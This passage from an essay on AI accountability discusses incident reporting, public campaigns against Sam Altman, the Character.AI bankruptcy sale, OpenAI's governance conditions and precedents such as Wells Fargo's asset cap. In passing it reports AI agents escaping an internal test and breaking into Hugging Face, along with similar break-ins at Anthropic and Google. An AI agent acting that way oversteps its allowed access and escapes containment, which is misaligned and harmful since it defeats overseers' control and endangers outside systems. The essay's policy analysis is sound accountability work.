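It would also have to treat people differently according to their power. An engineer who reports their own mistake on time should keep their job, and the law should penalise a manager who retaliates. The chief executive should have a personal duty to make sure reports reach the regulator, with a penalty for withholding one. That resembles the British rule for managers whose companies withhold information from Ofcom.

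Regulators also need a way to learn from an incident without having to decide who was at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in damages suits, though they can gather the same facts themselves. AI has no equivalent board. OpenAI set the terms on which the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in. It gave them a few days on site and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach, Nolan reported. Outside investigators who depend on a company for access have a reason not to annoy it, so a public board would need legal power to demand records.

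Confidentiality is harder to offer in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written any report in NASA's database, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Readers would often guess which one had lost control of its agents. Starting in 2027, California will publish only anonymous, combined incident figures each year. A regulator could instead publish each incident with the company's name after a short delay, which would give other companies time to check for the same fault.

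A company could also abuse the waiver by reporting every break-in promptly but never fixing the cause. The FAA limits this by refusing the waiver to pilots with a violation in the past five years. An AI regulator could refuse it when the same kind of failure happens again, because the company would already have been warned.

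## What do public campaigns against founders achieve?

Employees and journalists who uncover a problem at an AI company can go to court or to a regulator, or they can try to persuade customers, investors, staff and politicians that its founder is unfit to run it. Between April 2025 and May 2026, former employees, watchdog groups, reporters and a rival all accused Sam Altman of dishonesty, but he kept his job. OpenAI conceded more to a campaign about its legal structure, which made a demand that state officials could enforce.

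A founder's bad reputation can reduce a company's sales. Economists estimate that Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the US without Elon Musk's politics. But nobody has shown that such pressure makes products safer, and some of the strongest pressure has come from competitors.

### The accusations against Sam Altman

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to let them support Musk's lawsuit against the company. In their brief, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They wanted OpenAI's non-profit to keep control of the company. One of them, Todor Markov, also called Altman a "person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about agreements that stopped former employees from criticising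 the company.

OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked for Anthropic. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual claims and didn't help her with the legal questions.

Two months later, two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) accuses Altman of repeatedly lying to board members, and OpenAI of planning a restructuring that would weaken its legal obligations. Fortune (2025) reported that the groups drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and that much of the material was already public. The groups called for responsible governance and ethical leadership, but it's hard to say what OpenAI would have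 had to do to satisfy them.

Filonov reported that the compilers said they had received no money or help from Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project in the Musk case, asking about its funding and contacts. An OpenAI executive said the company wanted to know who was behind the groups opposing its restructuring. The Midas Project's founder saw the subpoena as intimidation.

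The *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026 had better evidence. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people and described internal memos by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The reporters called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Documents written at the time are harder to dismiss than the memories of people who later fell out with Altman, though Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI. The reporters made no formal demand but questioned whether Altman could be trusted with so much power, and he replied in a blog post, as AI Directory noted.

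Musk, by contrast, asked a court to remove Altman. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The defendants said that Musk had known of the plans all along, and Altman described himself in testimony as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson".

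In May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (WMOT, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had earlier dismissed the claims against Mark Zuckerberg, accepted it. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) notes that the jurors never considered the merits of his claims, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled anyone.

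Altman's critics did attract officials' attention. Florida's lawsuit, for example, draws on the *New Yorker* article. In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about potential conflicts of interest, concerned that he might be using OpenAI to raise the value of other companies in which he had a stake. It asked for documents going back to 2015, but its inquiry does not cover whether OpenAI tests its models properly.

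Most of the public was barely aware of the argument. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults two weeks after the article appeared, found that about 28% had an unfavourable view of Altman, 18% had a favourable one, and 31% were not familiar with him. One poll can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind.

### A campaign about OpenAI's structure

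Less than two weeks after the former employees went to court, a group that included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. The group asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated, to stop the restructuring from taking control away from the non-profit. Fortune reported that the group also sent the letter to the non-profit's directors.

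On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, which it said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In October the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions. Under those conditions, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions, and the non-profit's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI had already made a similar commitment to governments, but state officials can enforce this one. The campaigners did not get everything they wanted, since OpenAI dropped the cap on what investors could earn.

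The campaigners had a great advantage over Altman's accusers because the attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring without deciding whether he was honest. Anyone could also check afterwards who controlled the company. But Musk was attacking the same plan in court at the time, and the accusations against Altman may have made officials more suspicious of it, so it's impossible to say how much of the result came from the letter.

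### Why people blame the leader

In 1985 the management researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich coined the term "romance of leadership" for people's habit of attributing an organisation's results to its leader. In three experiments, described in Bligh and Schyns's *The Romance Lives On*, they asked participants to judge what had caused an event at an organisation. When the outcome was extremely good or bad, participants were more likely to credit or blame the leader than subordinates or outside forces, even though all were equally likely causes.

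Gibson and Schroeder found in 2003 that observers tended to give senior managers more blame than credit, and junior staff more credit than blame. Observers also blamed groups less than individuals, even though only the label differed. A campaigner who says that OpenAI's release process failed can therefore expect less outrage than one who says that Altman overruled his staff.

*'No More Heroes'* (Collinson, Jones and Grint, 2018) restates the 1985 argument that leaders usually have much less influence over results than people think, but blaming the leader isn't always a mistake. Altman has the final say on OpenAI's releases, so much of the blame for a reckless launch would belong to him. His share of the blame for the agents' escape from an internal test is less clear.

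Blaming a leader may also hurt the company less than campaigners expect. In a 1987 experiment, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company. The students rated its performance more highly if the sheet credited its leaders for its success. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues ran four versions of this experiment in *The Romance of Leadership* and couldn't reproduce the result.

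Two of the new versions, each with almost 600 participants, included a failing company and attributed its failure to either its leader or the market. Participants thought worse of a failing company, but the stated cause made no difference. In the last experiment, blaming the leader also didn't make people less willing to buy from the company, invest in it or work there. The company and its leader were fictional, though, and people may react differently to a founder they have disliked for years.

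### What Musk's politics cost Tesla

Musk is the best-documented case of a founder whose reputation hurt his company. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each US county from March 2020 to April 2025. It treats October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, as the moment his politics began to matter to car buyers.

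Simply comparing how Tesla sales changed in Democratic and Republican counties after that date would be misleading, because demand had already been growing faster in Democratic counties. Gillingham and colleagues accounted for this in two ways.

One estimate of Musk's effect on Tesla sales assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Before October 2022, monthly Tesla registrations per 10,000 vehicles grew by about 0.15 more each month in a hypothetical all-Democratic county than in an all-Republican one. Afterwards, the gap between the two shrank by about 0.05 a month. The researchers attribute this change in trend, about 0.2 a month, to Musk. Registrations of other electric and hybrid cars gained almost exactly as much as Tesla lost, so buyers seem to have switched brands rather than given up on buying a car.

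The other method compares Tesla with those other cars in the same places. Before October 2022, the difference between them changed in much the same way in Democratic and Republican counties, so a later divergence between the two groups of counties is better evidence of an effect specific to Tesla.

The two methods give lost sales of 1.02 million and 1.26 million cars, or 67% and 83% of what Tesla actually sold in the period. Rivals' sales of electric and hybrid cars were 17% to 22% higher as a result. Both estimates assume that Musk's politics neither attracted nor repelled Republican buyers. Surveys suggest this is roughly right, but if he did attract them, the true loss was smaller.

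Industry analysts were sceptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's best year in the US was 2023, when it sold around 671,000 cars, and the study implies that it would have sold about a million a year without Musk's political activity. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many. Tesla's ageing models and stronger competitors also hurt sales, and the estimates are too high if these factors put off Democrats more than Republicans. It is much more certain that Musk's political activity reduced sales than how large the reduction was.

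Musk left his government post in May 2025, after saying he would spend more time on Tesla. But in November that year, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for him worth up to about $1 trillion, which shows that a founder can lose the company many customers and still keep the support of the people who could remove him.

### What boycotts usually achieve

Most boycotts do much less damage. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) is an event study of boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005. On average, the target's share price fell 0.46% below its expected level when activists announced the boycott, but results varied so widely that many targets' shares must have risen. Large companies lost more, while companies with a strong reputation and plenty of cash lost less.

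Newspaper coverage of a boycott hurt a company's share price more than the boycott's announcement did. Kellogg School (2011) put the loss at nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage. King, who teaches at Kellogg, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little impact on sales and that companies worry more about their reputation.

Studies that King cites estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. The estimate covers only boycotts that the press noticed, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

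These findings apply poorly to OpenAI, which was worth about $850 billion at the time of the Musk trial but had no publicly traded shares. Bad publicity could still make it harder to recruit staff or raise money, but outsiders could not see the damage in a daily share price.

OpenAI lost some customers. QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in January 2026, gained support from people angry that Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump. Everything-PR (2026) notes that OpenAI calls its employees' political giving personal, and that QuitGPT's count of more than 2.5 million pledges is the organisers' own. When OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% and downloads fell 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview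 with psstpsst, the organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%. Neither figure measures how many users OpenAI lost, because a large percentage rise from a few uninstalls a day can still be a small loss for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Political campaigns against a founder can also attract customers to the company. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that shoppers barely respond on average to bad news about companies' social and environmental conduct, partly because some approve of what others condemn. Tesla was unusually exposed because Democrats were its best customers. OpenAI may be better protected, since Axios (2026) reports that Republicans now score its reputation 12 points higher than Democrats do, compared with one point in 2024.

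### Why reputation is a poor measure of safety

All this research measures sales, share prices or opinions. Tesla lost customers because of Musk's politics, and the study of those losses has no data on crashes. If his politics had been popular, the same cars would have sold better but been no safer.

Polls of AI leaders have the same problem. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, TechSpot reported on a survey of young adults' trust in technology chief executives. Altman was the second most trusted, with 31%, ahead of Musk with 30%, Zuckerberg with 29% and Amodei with 24%. Amodei's low score may mean that people haven't heard of him. *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (Verasight, 2026) found that 50% of adults were not familiar with him. His company, Anthropic, ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the Axios survey.

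Customers also can't respond to dangers they never hear about, such as the Gemini break-ins that Google kept quiet. A founder who fears being singled out in the press has one more reason not to disclose such dangers.

To find out whether campaigns make AI safer, researchers would need comparable counts of serious incidents from before and after the campaigns, at both targeted companies and others. Those counts don't exist because companies still mostly decide which incidents to publish.

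### The costs of making it personal

#### Rivals can use safety as a weapon

Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI, so he stood to gain commercially if a court removed Altman. The public seems to have noticed the conflict between his warnings and his business. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents were struck by his warnings about AI, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk.

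Few people know a founder well enough to accuse them of lying to the board, and in AI many of those people now run or work for a competitor. Their accusations can still be true, so it makes sense to discount their opinions but take their documents seriously. The Sutskever and Amodei memos are more useful evidence than anything either man might say about Altman today.

A boycott can also help a rival, whether or not its organisers want that. Claude gained users as people left ChatGPT in protest. But Anthropic later found break-ins in its own tests, so customers who switched for safety reasons had moved to a company with a similar problem.

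#### Threats and violence

There were attacks on Altman's home in April 2026. The reporter Ronan Farrow had just recorded an interview about his article when the full extent of the attacks became known, according to Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. The timing doesn't prove that the article and the attacks were connected. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to non-violence. During the backlash against Musk, vandals set fire to Tesla cars and attacked showrooms, whose staff had no influence over his politics.

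Violence against executives is wrong, and it also damages peaceful campaigns. A company can use an attack to portray all its critics as dangerous. Founders who need bodyguards will meet fewer members of the public, and employees may hesitate to speak to reporters if they fear a colleague could get hurt.

Campaigners can't control everyone who reads their work, but they can reduce the risk of violence. An accusation that names a decision and cites a document gives readers something to check. A claim that one man is about to destroy humanity is more likely to make an unstable reader think that removing him would solve the problem.

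#### Mistaking a resignation for a remedy

"Altman must go" is a simple demand that journalists can easily report, and everyone would know whether it had succeeded. But if Musk's lawsuit had removed Altman, a successor would have run the same company unless the court also changed how it worked. Boeing's safety problems continued after it dismissed its chief executive. The public can also lose interest after a resignation, before anyone has fixed the fault.

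### When one person makes the decision

The best argument for personal campaigns is that there may be nobody else to pressure. King observes that activists turn to disruptive tactics because companies leave decisions to a few senior managers and give outsiders few ordinary ways to influence them. Writing to Meta's board is nearly pointless if Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes, disagrees. Altman has no such control over OpenAI, but his quick return after its board dismissed him in 2023 gives critics some reason to doubt that the board can restrain him.

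Pressure on a powerful founder often leads to a public statement. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Senator Hawley pushed Zuckerberg to apologise to parents whose children were harmed on social media, and Zuckerberg did. Meta introduced more restrictive Instagram accounts for teenagers that September, but by then it was also facing lawsuits from dozens of states, so the timing is weak evidence that embarrassing Zuckerberg changed the product.

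A better example is a dispute at OpenAI in May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed that the company had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said publicly that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take away their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Markov complained about Altman's integrity because he didn't believe that Altman had been unaware of these agreements.

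The practice could end without anyone settling whether Altman was lying. The critics had documents and objected to a specific practice that he could stop, and the former employees could check whether he had. The change also mattered for safety because it left people who had worked on OpenAI's models freer to warn the public about them.

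## What remains when the leader leaves or the company is sold?

A new chief executive takes over the company's product, staff and lawsuits, but someone who buys a bankrupt company's assets usually gets the product without the lawsuits.

In the cases below, a leader's departure changed little by itself. The most effective tool was a federal limit on the growth of Wells Fargo, an American bank, because it stayed in force under three chief executives until regulators were satisfied with the bank's controls. No US regulator has a comparable power over AI developers.

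### Character.AI after its founders left

On 2 August 2024 Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language models. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas moved to Google with some of their research team, and Character.AI's general counsel became interim chief executive (Reuters, *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*). According to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024), Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals in the previous months, and regulators were already examining those deals.

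Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. If it had bought the whole company, it would also have taken on Character.AI's debts and lawsuits. Instead, most of the legal risk stayed with Character.AI, though families later sued Google too. The Wall Street Journal reported that co-founder Noam Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake.

From then on, the new managers could change the chatbots but couldn't afford to pay for the harm, because the service lost money every month. Google and the founders had the money but didn't run the service.

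Megan Garcia alleged in her lawsuit that the deal left only a shell of a company. The technology commentator Siegler similarly argues in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026) that Google "gutted" Character.AI, though he concedes that its safety problems began before the deal. The company was more than a shell at first. It ran the service for two more years, and in 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That was a bigger safety change than any the founders are known to have made. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators probably explain it better than the founders' absence does.

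But Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In its bankruptcy filings, the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

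More leaders left in 2026. Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI in June. In September Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who took many of his technical staff with him. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid out before it failed. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company got too little in return and was left insolvent or short of capital. Google signed its deal about ten weeks too early to fall within that period. State laws generally allow four years, and a bankrupt company's representatives can use those too, but they would find it hard to argue that $2.7 billion was too little for a non-exclusive licence. Any money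 that Character.AI itself paid to its shareholders would be easier to recover, since a company gets nothing useful in return for such a payment. Nobody is known to have brought either claim.

### How a bankruptcy sale clears away claims

A bankrupt US company can ask the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. People with claims share the sale price and can't pursue the buyer for the rest of what they are owed. Character.AI asked for this protection to the fullest extent the law allows, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

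*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) reported two winning bids in December 2026. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology, plus "certain Company claims". Together, the bids are about 2% of what Google paid in 2024. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

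Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. Any lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, followed by the lawyers and bankers who handle the bankruptcy. A family with an unsettled claim over a child's injury would share whatever is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

| Stage | Who could change the chatbots | Who could pay for harm |
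|---|---|---|
| Until August 2024 | The founders | The company, with its investors' money |
| August 2024 to October 2026 | The managers who replaced them | Google and the founders, if liable, and a company that was running out of cash |
| Bankruptcy | The managers, under a court's supervision | The same, but creditors must share what the company has |
| After the sale | Smirks and Pangs | Google and the founders, if liable, and what is left of the old company |

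Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Smirks and Pangs signed a contract in November, before the auction raised the price, in which it insisted that the court find it not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale. If the judge agrees, a teenager the chatbots harmed in 2025 will have no claim against the company that runs them in 2027. The buyer would still have to obey the law from the day it took over.

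Bankruptcy protects founders much less than it protects buyers. It pauses most lawsuits against the company but not normally those against other people, so Kentucky could still sue Shazeer and De Freitas. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, could not free its owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to drop them.

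#### Why courts protect the buyer

Suppose a bankrupt company's assets are worth $32 million, its victims have claims of $30 million, and other creditors of equal rank are owed $50 million. In a free-and-clear sale, everyone gets 40 cents on the dollar, so the victims get $12 million. If the victims could instead collect in full from the buyer, the buyer would offer only $2 million for the assets. The victims would get $30 million, and the other creditors would share $2 million.

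The federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where Character.AI filed, used similar reasoning in 2003. American Airlines had bought the assets of TWA, a bankrupt airline, and the court protected it from discrimination claims by TWA's staff. It reasoned that letting them pursue American would put them ahead of creditors with higher priority. A legislature could still rank injured children above suppliers and lenders, but only by changing the order of payment.

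The protection is weaker when the seller hid the problem. General Motors sold its main business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy without telling drivers about a faulty ignition switch. In 2016 another appeals court ruled that the sale had not wiped out those drivers' claims, because nobody had given them proper notice. Character.AI's users may be able to make a similar argument. State officials allege that the company told bidders about safety failures that it had not disclosed to the court or to users (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026).

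#### The users' conversations

Character.AI's chat histories were among the assets for sale. They covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors, and contained conversations about self-harm with chatbots posing as therapists. The company had promised in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale of Character.AI. The company's first draft contract included none of them, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed included promises from Character.AI about consent and age checks, but they lapse when the sale closes. Neither version bound the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

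The states then asked the judge to reject the terms. He let the bidding go ahead but made Character.AI reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose its bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The final deal leaves out the accounts and data of under-18s, an exclusion the states had asked for and got about seven weeks after they first intervened. Adults' chats will move to Smirks and Pangs, which has said it will keep up Character.AI's safety and privacy standards but has so far made this commitment only in a press release.

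Excluding children's accounts from the sale may not remove their conversations from the product, because a model can retain traces of its training data. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to wait until someone has checked how the company built its models. He cites Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders that made the weight-loss company WW and the photo app Everalbum destroy models they had built with improperly collected data. Such an order would work whoever owned the company, because it deals with the dangerous asset itself. But it would also destroy much of what the bankrupt company has to sell, which could leave less money for victims.

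### Do OpenAI's rules bind its next chief executive?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the company, so no investor could outvote it. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

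Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dismissal therefore changed the board more than the management. If the staff had carried out their threat to leave, the non-profit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders can't tell whose account the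 evidence supports. The board reinstated Altman as a director, appointed three more directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California imposed stronger rules in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Besides the directors' duty to put the mission first on safety questions and the safety committee's power to halt a release, the main conditions were that:

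- the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- the safety committee can step in even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow a release;
- the committee's chair can't be a director of the company, though he may observe its board meetings; and
- the company must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

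These conditions apply to the company and the Foundation, so they would still apply under a new chief executive. That is an improvement on 2023, when any promise about safety depended on whoever sat on the board. The conditions let the committee stop a release but don't specify when it must, so if it approved every model, the attorneys general would struggle to show that anyone had broken a promise. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though Delaware asked for at least two who don't, including the committee's chair, within a year.

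The conditions also wouldn't help if OpenAI's staff and technology moved elsewhere, as Character.AI's did. They didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened nine months after the conditions took effect, during an internal test rather than a release.

### Wells Fargo under three chief executives

Wells Fargo set its branch staff such high sales targets that they opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to regulators and the city of Los Angeles, and said it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. Few of those employees had any say over the targets.

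John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned amid public anger five weeks after the settlement. The board cancelled or took back about $69 million of his pay, but he still left with shares and pension benefits worth more than $100 million. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, banned him from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million.

Carrie Tolstedt, who had run Wells Fargo's branches, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. The charge was for hiding the bank's sales misconduct from examiners, not for causing it. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation, and she agreed to a ban from the banking industry and a $17 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC took until January 2025 to decide its cases against three other former executives.

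In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank also agreed to replace four directors. The cap would stay until the bank had improved its board's oversight and its risk management, and an outside reviewer had checked the work.

Tim Sloan, a Wells Fargo veteran who had succeeded Stumpf, resigned in 2019 with the cap still in place. An interim chief executive served for a few months before the board hired Charles Scharf from outside, and Scharf replaced much of the senior management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. In that time, Wells Fargo's rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

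Stumpf's departure did not fix Wells Fargo. In 2018 regulators fined the bank $1 billion over unfair mortgage fees and car insurance that borrowers didn't need. In 2022 it agreed to pay $3.7 billion over mistakes in car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. Some of that conduct began before Stumpf left, but it suggests the problem went well beyond him and his sales targets.

The cap cost Wells Fargo more each year as its rivals grew, whereas a company pays a fine only once. A chief executive could end it only by satisfying the regulator. The cap also gave the board a reason to hire someone who would fix the bank's problems. Nobody can separate the cap's effect from that of Scharf's new team, and a regulator's decision to lift an order is only indirect evidence that customers are safer.

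The cap also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to loosen it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. A similar order might stop an AI developer from training a larger model or adding users until inspectors had checked its repairs. That would also hurt patients and businesses that relied on the model, though they could probably switch to a competitor more easily than a small firm could change banks in a crisis.

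| Action | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismissed Altman | Immediate, and reversed within five days | Three directors left |
| Stumpf resigned from Wells Fargo | Five weeks after the settlement | A colleague took over and the problems continued |
| The OCC banned and fined Stumpf | More than three years after the settlement | He can't work in banking |
| Tolstedt was convicted and sentenced | Seven years after the settlement | She received probation and a ban |
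| The Federal Reserve capped the bank | 17 months after the settlement, then seven years in force | New directors, new managers and stronger controls |
| Two states set conditions for OpenAI | Ten months after it published its first plan | A safety committee that can halt a release |
| States objected to Character.AI's sale | About seven weeks | The sale left out under-18s' accounts |

### Rules that bind a successor or a buyer

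The British handover rules for senior bankers prevent a new manager from pleading ignorance of known problems, but they don't require anyone to solve them. Boeing had already replaced its chief executive when a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in 2024. An AI law could go further by requiring a new chief executive to sign, within 90 days, a list of unresolved safety problems with a date for fixing each one. Candidates might refuse the job at a company with a long list, which would give the outgoing board a reason to fix problems before it started looking for a successor.

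Buyers are harder to bind. Under the usual American rule, someone who buys a company's assets, but not the company itself, does not take on its liabilities. Courts make four exceptions, which lawyers call successor liability:

1. the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities;
2. the sale was really a merger;
3. the buyer is the same business under a new name, usually with the same owners; or
4. the parties arranged the sale to escape the debts.

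California adds a fifth exception. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer was making the same ladders under the same name. The California Supreme Court let him sue the buyer because the sale had left him with nobody else to sue and because the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation. A user harmed by a chatbot could make the same argument against its new owner if the court treated the chatbot as a product. But only some states accept the exception, and the argument would probably fail after a free-and-clear bankruptcy sale.

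Environmental law offers a stronger approach. The current owner of a contaminated site in the US may have to pay to clean it up even if a previous owner caused the pollution, so buyers test the soil before they bid. If lawmakers made the owner of an AI model responsible for known dangers in it, buyers would inspect the training data and the incident records, and would pay less for a model with a bad history. The lower price would reduce the value of the founder's shares, so the founder would bear some of the cost in advance. A licence-and-hire deal like Google's would avoid the rule unless the rule also covered anyone who took most of a company's technology and staff.

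Orders against a company generally survive if someone buys the whole company. Twitter was under an FTC order about users' data when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and the order still applied. A few weeks later he wanted to give outside journalists full access to the company's internal systems, but according to the FTC, security staff limited the access because of the order. In 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a judge to end the order, and he refused. The order restrained a powerful new owner, but only because employees were willing to enforce it, and the company's heads of security, privacy and compliance had all resigned within two weeks of the takeover.

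### An order that follows the founder

In 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an online service for ordering alcohol. The FTC alleged that James Cory Rellas, Drizly's co-founder and chief executive, had hired senior executives for finance, marketing and other functions but nobody to run security, even after an earlier incident exposed the weakness.

The FTC's final order, issued in January 2023, covered both Drizly and Rellas. For ten years, Rellas must set up a security programme at any business that holds personal data on more than 25,000 people if he is its majority owner, its chief executive, or a senior officer responsible for security. He paid no fine and can work wherever he likes. Uber, which had bought Drizly in 2021, closed it in 2024. That left little for the company's part of the order to apply to, but Rellas must obey his part until 2033.

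The order is useful because founders often start another company. It also places almost no burden on a careful founder, so it avoids much of the excessive caution that large penalties can cause. But it only works if the FTC checks on him, and it doesn't compensate anyone. Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to naming Rellas, arguing that the agency was substituting its own judgment for a chief executive's about which problems deserve the most attention.

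An order with the same wording would have had little effect on Shazeer, because he moved to Google and then to OpenAI without becoming the chief executive or majority owner of either. An order for AI would need to cover anyone who directs the training or release of a model, whatever their title. It would also need to define an adequate safety programme, which is harder for a chatbot than for a customer database.

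### Founders who leave the job but keep the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019 but together kept a majority of the shareholder votes. An order that applied to them only while they held those posts would not have restricted how they used their votes afterward.

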